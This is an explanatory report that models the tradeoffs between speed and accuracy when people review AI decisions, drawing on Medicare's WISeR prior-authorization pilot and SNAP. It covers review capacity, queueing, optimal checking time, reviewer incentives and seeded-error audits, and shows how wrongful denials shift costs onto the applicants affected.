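# Speed versus accuracy when people review AI decisions, and who pays for the errors that get through

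## Human review of AI decisions, and who is affected by mistakes

In human review of AI decisions, usually called human-in-the-loop, a person can check, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. Insurers use it to decide which treatments they will pay for, and public agencies and online platforms use it for decisions about benefits, accounts and posts. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large American health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, the step at which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before it happens.

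An organisation that wants to complete many decisions in a given period has to limit the time its staff spend checking each one. That limit also determines how many mistakes get through, even if no one records the number.

### From request to appeal

A tool supplier builds the AI system. The operator runs the workflow and is responsible for its decisions, and its reviewers check the AI output. The affected person is someone whose access depends on the decision but who had no part in making it. Third parties, such as the doctor who sent the request, a patient's family, taxpayers or other users of a platform, can also gain or lose. The EU's AI Act uses different names. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the supplier is a "provider", the organisation using the system is a "deployer", and "operator" covers both, along with manufacturers, importers and distributors.

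In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It requires advance review of treatments that Medicare considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections near the spine. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure. A doctor sends a request with the patient's records to a private technology company. The company confirms that the request falls under the pilot, then uses its software and its clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days. If not, a clinician must review the request before the company refuses it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two when delay could endanger the patient.

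After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and can ask to argue the case with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also provide the treatment, bill Medicare, and appeal the denial through the ordinary Medicare process. If a doctor doesn't ask in advance, the claim gets the same review after treatment and before payment.

In WISeR, the same company supplies and operates the tool, while Medicare pays for whatever the company approves. The company earns a share of the spending its refusals prevent, but loses its payment for a refusal if a resubmission within 120 days or an appeal reverses it. It therefore earns as much from a mistaken refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one. An appeal is the only stage that the patient's side has to start, and Mello and colleagues point out that patients contest only a small fraction of denials, partly because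 they find the letters hard to understand. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, covers only the people who appealed.

### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

A wrongful denial is a decision to refuse access to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful approval is a decision to give access to someone who should not have it. These terms are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the system searches for. Engineers often call a wrongful denial a false positive because many of these systems search for reasons to refuse, but in a system that searches for eligible people, the same mistake is a false negative.

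A wrongful denial usually hurts the person denied, who goes without the treatment or the money, pays privately, or spends weeks on an appeal. The operator may lose very little. An insurer, for example, keeps the money unless somebody reverses the decision. Wrongful approvals mostly cost whoever funds the access, which may be the operator, its other customers or taxpayers. They sometimes harm third parties, as when a platform lets a fraudster keep an account. An operator is shifting costs when it saves time or money through a choice whose losses fall on others.

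*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives an example from prior authorization. An AI model assigns probabilities to several possible diagnoses for one patient, and the estimated risk of 5.57% is high enough for the insurer's rule to approve the test. But the request form carries diagnosis codes. If it lists only the two harmless explanations, which together have a 70% probability, the same rule denies the test. If it lists only the serious ones, the risk appears to be about 18%. Whoever chooses the codes does not bear the clinical consequences, which the paper calls a form of moral hazard.

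Operators sometimes bear the cost of errors, but they can pass it on. American states decide who qualifies for SNAP, the federal food aid programme, but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits, so overpayments did not come out of state budgets. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a 2025 law that changes this. From October 2027, a state whose overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the charge, which would shift the cost to households.

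Total figures rarely separate the two kinds of mistake. In WISeR's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% from their earlier level and the other targeted services fell 19.5%, measured against the trend in states outside the pilot (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). The researchers could not tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary.

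In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 requests a day, 9,000 of them from eligible people. Its AI system makes the following recommendations.

| | AI recommends approval | AI recommends denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Ineligible | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 9,450 of 10,000 requests, so its accuracy is 94.5%. But 450 of the 1,350 people it would deny are eligible, so one denial in three is wrong. Although the system wrongly denies only 5% of eligible people, they outnumber ineligible people nine to one, so these errors make up a large share of denials. By contrast, only about one approval in 87 is wrong. A supplier may quote the 94.5% accuracy, but the one-in-three error rate is the figure that matters for deciding whether a denial deserves a second look.

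### The capacity condition

With wrong answers so concentrated among the denials, the agency has good reason to send its reviewers the denials and let the approvals go straight out. The 100 wrongful approvals then become escaped errors, meaning errors that pass review, or miss it, and take effect. How many of the 450 wrongful denials join them depends first on arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes V for the number of outputs that need review in a period, L for the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and C for the reviewer time available, which is the review capacity. Proper review is possible only if

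V × L ≤ C

Naito presents the inequality as a hypothesis about institutions and has not calibrated it on real ones, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. Suppose the agency employs six reviewers, each with 300 minutes a day for checking, and a proper check takes 10 minutes. Then C is 1,800 minutes a day, while V × L, the time needed to check all 1,350 denials, is 13,500, which would require 45 reviewers. With six, the agency can spend 80 seconds on every denial, or check 180 properly and let the other 1,170 through unread. It can also insist on 10 minutes for each denial and let people wait.

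If unchecked cases wait for review, reviewers complete 180 checks a day and the backlog grows by 1,170 cases a day. After ten working days, the backlog is 11,700 cases, and the last person in line must wait another 65 working days. Naito uses Little's law, under which expected delay equals backlog divided by throughput, to show that delay grows without limit if the backlog does.

Queues form even when reviewers have enough total time for the work, because requests arrive irregularly. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a review team as a single queue with load ρ, the demand for reviewer time divided by capacity. The average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 4 at 80% load, 19 at 95%, and grows without bound as load approaches 100%. To keep waits tolerable, an operator therefore has to keep demand (V × L) some way below capacity (C), and the spare capacity looks like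 idle staff in the budget.

Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that five weeks into the WISeR pilot, CMS told Genzeon, the company handling New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days despite the three-day limit. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes.

Making reviews less thorough hides the shortage better. Eighty seconds is short compared with the times in a SNAP case study that Chohlas-Wood uses as a benchmark, where experienced caseworkers took just under 5 minutes to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes to check more of the file. Research cited by Naito gives some evidence of what happens when review time shrinks. After promotions that cut the hours they could spend per application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less often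 valid.

At the extreme, reviewers rubber-stamp AI outputs, approving them without examination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind of oversight, and says it decays into rubber-stamping under pressure for throughput. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, also contributes. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary of the file gives medical reviewers the "right" answer before they have read anything, and they call the result a "toothless human-in-the-loop". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends that operators test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they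 need. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, covers part of that list. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per case.

Rushed review also makes the operator's own records misleading. In Naito's notation, if p is the probability that an output is wrong and d the probability that a reviewer notices, the operator finds Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). In the example, Vp, the total number of errors, is 450. If haste lowers d from 0.8 to 0.2, the wrongful denials that get through rise from 90 to 360, while recorded errors fall from 360 to 90. A manager who looks only at the records would conclude that the AI had improved. Naito proposes periodic audits with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the review queue to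 test whether reviewers catch them.

The agency's remaining option is to check a share of the denials properly. If it picks 180 at random and its reviewers judge every one correctly, they reverse about 60 wrongful denials and leave 390 in place. Choosing cases more carefully would catch more. Many states already use statistical risk scores to choose SNAP cases for a second check, and Chohlas-Wood simulates adding an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies in the file. Under the main assumptions, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review using both. One of those assumptions is that the tool flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, which nobody has yet shown in practice. The tool also cannot flag income that an applicant never disclosed.

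*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers at work. WISeR uses track record to decide whose requests are reviewed. A doctor or clinic with at least ten requests and 90% approvals in an assessment period can skip review for a year or more, apart from a few spot checks. A check is worth its cost only if the AI error rate is above the break-even rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch.

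### Why affected people also want speed

Slow review can also hurt patients. While a request for treatment waits, an eligible patient is in much the same position as one the insurer has refused. Hanson cites a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, which found that procedures that used to be complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval under WISeR. The hospitals have their own interest in the matter, and the survey does not show how individual patients fared, but a wait that long is a burden even for a patient who is eventually approved.

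Automation can shorten such waits. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests, and Mello and colleagues consider the clearly allowable ones well suited to automation, since medical reviewers could then spend their time on harder cases. The example agency benefits in the same way from reviewing only its denials, because 8,550 eligible people get a correct answer immediately. If its six reviewers spent 10 minutes on each of the 10,000 requests it receives in a day, they would need more than 55 working days to finish.

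## Models of how much review is worth doing

The 10 minutes allowed for a proper check in the example agency was a guess. The right length depends on how quickly reviewers find errors, what their time costs and how much harm a missed error does. Longer checks catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the one before, so at some point another minute of review costs more than the harm it prevents.

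### Checking as a search

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the probability that a reviewer finds it within t minutes is

d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 6 minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 6 minutes and an 86% chance within 12. The formula describes someone who looks steadily and has no better idea where to look in the tenth minute than in the first.

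The formula comes from the Second World War. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues' work on anti-submarine warfare for the US Navy. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) used the formula to work out how best to distribute limited search effort. Industrial engineers later applied similar reasoning to factories. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies in which speed affected inspectors' accuracy in much the same way whatever the product. It also shows how to calculate the most economical speed and the number of inspectors a factory needs.

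The example agency issues 1,350 denials a day, 450 of them wrongful. Suppose that κ is 6 minutes, a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, and each escaped wrongful denial costs the people affected a total of $412. Suppose also that reversing a denial takes no extra time and that reviewers never reverse a correct one. With 80-second checks, reviewers then have a 20% chance of catching each wrongful denial and catch about 90 of the 450. With 10-minute checks, they have an 81% chance and catch about 365.

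The best time to stop checking is when another minute would cost as much as it saves. If p is the AI error rate, here one in three, and c is the loss from an escaped error, the probability that a denial still contains an undiscovered error after t minutes is p × e^(−t/κ). If an error remains, the reviewer finds it in the next minute with a probability of roughly 1/κ, so that minute saves about p × e^(−t/κ) × c/κ. The saving is $22.89 at the start of a check and $4.32 after 10 minutes. After 18.8 minutes it has fallen to $1, the cost of a minute of review, so checking any longer costs more than it saves.

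Lijo's general solution, with all costs in reviewer-minutes, is

t* = κ × ln(p/b), where b = κ/(c − r)

Here r is the time it takes to correct an error once the reviewer has found it, and it is zero in the example. The break-even error rate is b, and if p is below b, it is best not to check. For the agency, b is 6/412, or about 1.46%. Its AI gets 33% of denials wrong, which is far above b, so the denials are worth reviewing at length.

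| Minutes per denial | Reviewers needed | Wrongful denials caught | Wrongful denials that escape | Reviewer cost per day | Losses from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 | $0 | $185,400 | $185,400 |
| 1.3 (80 seconds) | 6 | 90 | 360 | $1,800 | $148,500 | $150,300 |
| 10 | 45 | 365 | 85 | $13,500 | $35,000 | $48,500 |
| 18.8 | 85 | 430 | 20 | $25,400 | $8,100 | $33,500 |
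| 30 | 135 | 447 | 3 | $40,500 | $1,200 | $41,700 |

The cheapest policy needs about 85 reviewers and still lets through about 20 wrongful denials a day. Catching 17 of those 20 would take another 50 reviewers, who would cost more than twice as much as those 17 errors. The agency has only six reviewers. A seventh would cost $300 a day and catch about 13 more errors, which would otherwise cost $5,400.

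### What a better AI changes

When reviewers check for the best length of time, the proportion of outputs that are wrong and still get through is b, whatever the AI's error rate. Under the formula, they keep checking until the remaining risk falls to b, and a more accurate AI only lowers the risk they start from.

Suppose a new version of the agency's AI is wrong on one denial in 30 instead of one in three, and the number of denials stays the same. The best length for a check falls from 18.8 minutes to 5, and the agency needs 23 reviewers instead of 85. About 20 people a day still receive a wrongful denial, so the whole benefit of the better AI is saved review time. Wrongful denials start to fall only when the AI's error rate drops below 1.46% and the agency stops checking.

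Making errors easier to find helps the people wrongly denied. If the AI linked each reason for denial to the page of the file that supports it, and this halved κ to 3 minutes, the break-even rate would also halve. The best check would take 11.5 minutes, the agency would need 52 reviewers, and about 10 wrongful denials a day would get past review. Raising c has a similar effect on the number of errors that get through, but it requires more reviewer time. An operator that counts only part of the $412 in effect lowers c.

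In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a related model to show that a better AI can make some workers' work less valuable to their employer, even when the workers are fully rational and know exactly how reliable the AI is. A worker can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result, and chooses by weighing personal effort against personal reward. The employer values success and failure differently. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore make a worker switch from one to the other.

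### Too much trust, and proof that review can stop

Lijo's model also puts a price on mistaken confidence. If the agency's reviewers believe that the AI gets one denial in 30 wrong when the truth is one in three, they will spend 5 minutes on each denial instead of 18.8. They will look almost four times as productive. But 197 wrongful denials will escape each day instead of 20. The time saved is worth about $14 per denial and the additional errors cost $54, so the misplaced trust costs $40 per denial, or about $54,000 a day. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses

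κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per output. Too much suspicion costs less than too much trust. Underestimating the agency's error rate by a factor of three costs $5.41 per denial. A reviewer who overestimated it by the same factor would believe that every single denial was wrong, and would lose only $2.59 per denial in needless checking.

An operator can audit a sample of the AI's decisions to find out whether it is safe to stop checking. If the AI's error rate is exactly the break-even rate b, the probability that k audited decisions are all correct is (1 − b)^k, which falls below 5% when k reaches about 3/b. For the agency, this means that if auditors thoroughly examine 205 randomly chosen denials and find no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even. With the agency's present AI, auditors would almost certainly find an error within the first dozen.

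Even an AI with half the break-even error rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 205 audits without a mistake. Auditors who miss errors make the test too easy. If they spent 10 minutes on each denial and caught 81% of errors, they would need about 250 audits with no errors found to support the same conclusion. Lijo adds that the evidence covers only the kind of task the auditors looked at. An agency whose AI passes the test on housing benefit has learned little about how it handles disability claims, and a new version of the AI would need a new set of audits.

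### How much depends on the search curve

The exponential curve is a simplification. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic for many military uses but said it had definite drawbacks in others. Research on visual search gives it some support. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, a 2019 experiment, 28 people searched images for a target, and their search times fitted an exponential curve closely (R² = 0.946). Finding the flaw in a reasoned denial is a different task, which may require a reviewer to notice that two documents contradict each other.

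In that experiment's fitted equation, the chance of detection is zero for roughly the first 53 seconds and then rises as expected. Reviewers presumably need some time to open a file and understand what it is about. The delay hardly affects a 19-minute check, but it takes up most of an 80-second one.

On the pure exponential curve, the six reviewers catch 90 errors a day if they spend 80 seconds on every denial, but only 49 if they spend 10 minutes on each of 180 randomly chosen denials, because they find errors fastest at the start of a check. With a 53-second delay, they catch 33 errors with the short checks and 47 with the long ones. An agency with too few reviewers therefore needs to measure how their detection rate changes with time spent per denial before it can know whether to skim everything or read a sample.

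Lijo reran the model with other curves, in which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. The rate of escaped errors was no longer constant, and the simple formula for the best time no longer held. In all 12 comparisons, too much trust still made reviewers faster and less accurate, or at least no slower and no more accurate. That result doesn't depend on the curve, because a reviewer who expects fewer errors always has less reason to keep looking.

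Other assumptions shift the numbers by varying amounts:

- **Reviewers may stop when they find an error.** The main model has them read for the full time regardless. If they stop at the first error, the agency needs about 72 reviewers instead of 85, and 13 errors a day escape instead of 20. A better AI would then let slightly more errors through, since the reviewer would find fewer obvious faults and more clean files.
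- **Some errors may be impossible to find in the file.** Suppose a fifth of wrongful denials happen because the doctor left out a record. The best check is only about a minute shorter, but roughly 110 errors a day escape, and extra review time can't reduce the 90 that come from missing records.
- **A search may run out of places to look.** In the model there is always some chance of a missed error. In Lijo's own test on AI reviewers, a full check covered every line and nothing escaped.
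- **Checks may reverse correct decisions.** If reviewers wrongly overturned 2% of the agency's 900 correct denials, they would create 18 wrongful approvals a day. The cost of those would count against checking, and the break-even rate would rise.

An operator that doubts the curve can measure the tradeoff between time and errors directly. Lijo's method is to time both workflows, have auditors check the results without knowing which workflow produced them, and divide the time saved by the number of extra errors. Suppose the agency did this and the results matched the table. Cutting checks from 10 minutes to 80 seconds would save $11,700 a day and let through 275 more wrongful denials, so the change would be worthwhile only if each wrongful denial cost less than about $42.

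### When cases wait in line

In Lijo's model, a minute of review costs only the reviewer's wage, and the delay to others who are waiting is left out. A team of 85 reviewers with enough work for 84.5 would be busy more than 99% of the time, and its queue would be very long. Keeping reviewers busy only 80% of the time would take about 106 of them.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ), in which ρ is the load, is only one part of Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for the average wait before a reviewer starts on a task. The whole formula, a standard result from the 1930s, is

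W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

where m is the average reviewer time per task and v measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). When every task takes the same time, v is zero. Variation lengthens the queue because long tasks take up a large part of the day, so a new arrival is more likely to land behind one.

AI assistance tends to lower the average time per task (m) and raise its variability (v). Most AI drafts need only a quick review, but some errors get through and take hours to correct later. Suppose a team's manual tasks each take exactly 30 minutes. With AI, every task needs 10 minutes of review, and one in ten needs a further 100 minutes of rework. The average falls to 20 minutes, but the tasks that need rework take up more than half of the team's working time.

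| | Manual | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer time per task | 30 min | 20 min |
| Average wait, one task every 100 minutes | 6.4 min | 8.1 min |
| Average wait, one task every 40 minutes | 45 min | 32.5 min |
| Average wait, one task every 25 minutes | grows without limit | 130 min |

When work is light, the AI-assisted team is quicker per task but has the longer queue, which Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance wedge. The two teams' waits are equal, at 20 minutes, when a task arrives every 52.5 minutes. When tasks arrive more often than that, the manual team is so close to capacity that the AI-assisted team's shorter average task time matters more than its greater variation.

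The wedge is easy to overstate because W leaves out the time the task itself takes. When one task arrives every 100 minutes, the total is 36.4 minutes for manual work and 28.1 minutes with AI, so AI is still faster overall. Bartolucci and Vivo's own example is less favourable to AI, which cuts average reviewer time only from 60 minutes to 51 and makes it much more variable. When 0.6 tasks arrive an hour, a task in that example takes about 110 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI.

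At the highest rate in the table, the manual team can't keep up. Sending more than half of the tasks through the AI route makes the queue stable, but only because that route averages 20 minutes per task (10 of review and 10 of rework), compared with 30 for manual work. If one task in five needed rework, the AI route would also average 30 minutes and wouldn't help the team keep up.

All of this assumes that the team deals with its own escaped errors. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that when errors land on customers or other departments, an AI workflow seems to take less work than it really does. Suppose that in the example the 100 minutes of rework fell on applicants, who had to telephone, find documents and file again. With one task arriving every 40 minutes, the team would record 10 minutes per task and an average wait of 1.7 minutes instead of 32.5, even though the AI had not improved. In the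 example agency, a wrongful denial that nobody appeals never returns to the queue.

### Why a growing queue makes it rational to check less

Bartolucci and Vivo combine the queue with the same search curve. A reviewer glances at an AI draft, notices warning signs such as a missing calculation or a vague citation, and estimates the risk that it is wrong. The reviewer then decides whether to check it and for how long. The solution has the same form as Lijo's, with one difference: a minute of checking costs not just the reviewer's wage but θ (theta), the cost of the delay it causes for everyone in the queue. Drafts go out unread when their estimated risk is below

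θ × κ/K

where K is the loss from an escaped error. At θ = $1 and K = $412, this is the agency's break-even rate of 1.46%.

The threshold θ rises as the queue grows, because delay raises the cost of each minute. If delay raised that cost to $5, θ would be 7.3%, the best check would shorten from 18.8 minutes to 9, and about 98 wrongful denials a day would get through instead of 20. At about $18 a minute, the best check lasts 80 seconds. Above $22.89 a minute, no check is worthwhile, even though one denial in three is wrong.

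In the model, for a given mix of task lengths, θ is at least 16 times as high at 95% load as at 80%. It also depends on how reviewers respond to it. Checking less shortens the queue, but the extra errors that escape come back as rework and lengthen it again, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ that is consistent with the behaviour it produces. In one illustration, they make risky drafts more common while keeping the number of tasks the same, and the chance of error below which drafts go out unread rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Sometimes more than one value of θ fits, which would mean that the same team with the same work could settle into either careful or careless checking. In those cases, they report the least congested solution.

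These results don't depend on reviewers being tired or biased. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, had found something similar for medical and other diagnostic services, where each additional test improves the diagnosis but delays the next customer. The best policy is to stop testing sooner as the queue lengthens, and sometimes even to give a diagnosis that the test results contradict. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested such a model in the laboratory and found that participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy.

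Checking less is rational only if the number of reviewers is fixed. With six reviewers, another minute of checking at the agency saves about $18 and costs $1, so it makes sense to hire more. Naito expects AI to increase the volume of output faster than training and hiring can increase review capacity. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, calculates what happens when volume grows and capacity doesn't. If software can check 20% of outputs automatically and reviewers have time for half of the rest, the operator checks 60% in total. If the volume doubles, software still checks 20%, but the reviewers' share falls from 40% to 20%, so the total falls to 40%.

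The result also depends on whose costs go into θ and K. An operator that hears complaints about delay but never learns about wrongful denials will set θ too high and K too low, and so will check too little even by the model's own standard. Whose costs are counted can also matter for staffing. *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers* (Wang, Debo and colleagues, 2010), which models telephone advice and similar services, found that the manager's and the patient's costs from errors can affect the best number of staff in different ways.

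Bartolucci and Vivo assume a steady average rate of arrivals. Requests that come in bursts, for instance before a deadline, make waits longer and raise θ further. When people give up and leave the queue, waits get shorter and θ falls, which improves the operator's figures even though those people have gone without a decision.

The model also assumes that errors are accidental. In fraud detection or content moderation, people look for the cases that reviewers skip. If reviewers ignore claims below a fixed level of estimated risk, someone who learns that level can submit many claims just under it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest choosing some of the checks at random, so that no type of case is certain to go unread.

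## Models of why review gets skipped and who pays

The $412 in the example agency's calculation is the total loss to everyone affected when review misses one wrongful denial. A check of 18.8 minutes is best only for someone who bears all of that loss and also pays for the reviewer's time. Nobody in the workflow does both. Reviewers do the checking and usually lose nothing when a mistake gets through. The operator pays their wages and bears a small part of the loss, and most of the rest falls on the person denied. Review can therefore fail because the operator wants careful checks but can't get reviewers to do them, or because the operator is better off without careful checks.

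### Why a better AI makes attention expensive

An operator can see that a reviewer kept a file open for 10 minutes, but not whether the reviewer was reading it, so the obvious alternative is to pay for results. Suppose the agency pays a bonus whenever the final decision on a denial turns out to be right, and a reviewer would need 10 cents to make up for the extra effort and boredom of spending a minute reading closely instead of staring at the screen. If the AI gets one denial in three wrong, the tenth minute of a check raises the chance of a right decision by about one percentage point, so a reviewer will read closely for that minute only if the bonus is at least about $9.50. If the AI gets one in 30 wrong, the same minute adds a tenth as much and the bonus has to be $95. At one in 300, it has to be $953 per file, and the reviewer would collect it almost every time even without reading closely,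 because the AI is usually right.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove this in general. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort e to make and catches an AI error with probability q(e). The final decision is right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

where p is the AI's error rate. Effort affects the result only through p × q(e), so as p shrinks, effort makes less and less difference to anything the operator measures. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of right decisions, the expected pay that sustains a given level of effort is at least

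C/p

where C depends on the effort wanted. Pay can't be negative in the model, so the operator can't recover the money by charging reviewers a fee. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, had proved a special case in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox.

More elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues consider spot checks on a random sample, rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, and bonuses for high overall accuracy. Under any such rule that depends only on whether final decisions are right, pay for reviewers who don't mind risk must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/p). This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p, rising by a fixed amount with each tenfold drop in the AI's error rate, but it still has no limit.

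The proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An operator that knew the error rate p could do better with an all-or-nothing bonus for a batch of about 1/p files, but it would need the right answer to every file in the batch, which would leave it little need for the reviewer. The operator could also pay only for real errors caught, which the theorem doesn't cover. That keeps the average cost steady if reviewers don't mind risk. But if the AI is wrong once in 300 denials, the operator would pay a $953 prize about once in every 370 files, and it would have to verify every reversal because the prize gives reviewers a reason to reverse correct denials.

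These costs may lead a rational operator to settle for less oversight. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, lists three responses that follow from Bastani and Cachon's work: delay using the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier model that the economist Susan Athey helped develop. In that model, a firm may do better to leave decisions to people even when the AI would make better ones, because having the authority motivates people to pay attention.

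A firm can also redesign the job around careless work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always produces a result worth $100 and careless work produces it 80% of the time. Before AI, careful work takes $10 of effort and careless work takes $6. The firm has to pay $20 per success to make care worthwhile, because a careless worker would still be paid 80% of the time. Its profit is $80, compared with $74 if it pays $6 for careless work. AI then reduces the effort to $9 for careful work and $2 for careless work. Care now requires $35 per success, which leaves the firm $65, so it pays $2 for careless work and makes $78. Both sides are worse off, because the firm makes $2 less and the worker no longer earns $10 more than the effort is worth. The firm may be unable to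 prevent this, because workers in the model can adopt AI without asking.

### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose motivating reviewers with planted errors instead of relying on the AI's own mistakes. The operator replaces the AI's output with a wrong one on a randomly chosen share of files and pays a bonus each time a reviewer corrects a planted error. The reward for effort then depends on the share of files with planted errors and the size of the bonus, neither of which changes when the AI improves.

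If the agency planted errors in 5% of its files, a bonus of about $64 for each planted error caught would make 10 minutes of attention per file worthwhile, whatever the AI's error rate. The table compares the daily cost of bonuses for 1,350 denials.

| AI error rate on denials | Bonus for every right decision | Bonus for seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | $12,100 | $3,700 |
| 1 in 30 | $127,800 | $3,700 |
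| 1 in 300 | $1,290,000 | $3,700 |

At 5%, reviewers would read about 71 planted files, or seeds, a day. At 10 minutes each, these would occupy more than two people on top of the 45 who read the real files. Somebody also has to prepare the seeds and establish the right answers. Halving the number of seeds would require at least doubling the bonus. In a workflow that decides people's benefits, the operator must also make sure that no planted denial that gets past review reaches an applicant.

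Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. How much effort a reviewer puts into an ordinary file depends on how likely they think it is to be a seed. If reviewers at the agency put that probability at 80% of the true seeding rate, their best check would shorten from 10 minutes to about 8.7. If their suspicion fell below 1%, they would check only the files that looked planted.

Yin and colleagues think the hardest seeded errors to spot are past AI mistakes that people found and corrected, because they look exactly like real errors. But a pool of corrected mistakes contains only the kinds somebody has already noticed, so the bonus doesn't reward reviewers for finding new kinds. Invented errors are easier to produce in large numbers but can be too obvious.

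The evidence for the scheme so far comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues applied it to data labelling, using an opinion survey and a protein dataset, with simulated reviewers who responded to pay as in the theory. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data. In another simulation, reviewers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the operator expected, but still made some effort. These simulations don't show how human reviewers would react to planted mistakes.

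An operator that can observe whether reviewers check the AI's output can pay them for checking. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, adding such a reward leads more workers to verify the output, though the effect depends on how good they are at verifying.

### When the operator gains by not checking

Seeded errors are useful only to an operator that wants errors caught. Suppose that 12% of the people the agency wrongly denies appeal, and that each appeal costs the agency $100 to handle. A wrongful denial that gets past review then costs the agency $12 on average, while the person denied loses $400 through missed payments, borrowing and lost time.

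Lijo remarks that someone pays for an escaped error, and often it is someone else. His break-even formula, rearranged, says that checking is worthwhile for the decider only if an escaped error costs the decider more than

r + κ/p

With a search time κ of 6 minutes and a correction cost r of zero, the agency gains from checking only when more than $18 is at stake. Here only $12 is at stake, so the first minute of a check costs the agency $1 and saves it 67 cents, and its best checking time is zero.

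| Cost per day | No review | 18.8-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | $0 | $25,400 |
| Agency's losses from escaped errors | $5,400 | $200 |
| Agency's total | $5,400 | $25,600 |
| Losses of people wrongly denied | $180,000 | $7,900 |
| Everyone's total | $185,400 | $33,500 |

Skipping review saves the agency about $20,000 a day. The people it wrongly denies lose $180,000, about $172,000 more than under the best review. Even the agency's present six reviewers cost it more than they save. They cost $1,800 a day, and their 80-second checks save about $1,100 in appeals. The agency could save roughly $700 a day by dismissing them, but it would wrongly deny 90 more people.

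Once the agency's own loss passes $18 per error, it begins to check, and the effect is large at first.

| Agency's loss per escaped error | Agency's best check | Wrongful denials that escape per day |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | none | 450 |
| $18 | none | 450 |
| $50 | 6.1 minutes | 162 |
| $100 | 10.3 minutes | 81 |
| $412 | 18.8 minutes | 20 |

Like the reviewers' bonus, the threshold contains 1/p, so it rises as errors become rarer. If a better AI got only one denial in 30 wrong, the agency would need to lose $180 per error before it checked anything. Even if everyone wrongly denied appealed, costing the agency $100 each, it would let all the errors through. The threshold falls when errors are easier to find. If κ fell to 3 minutes, the threshold would drop to $9, and the agency would, out of self-interest, spend about 52 seconds on each denial and catch about 112 of the 450 errors.

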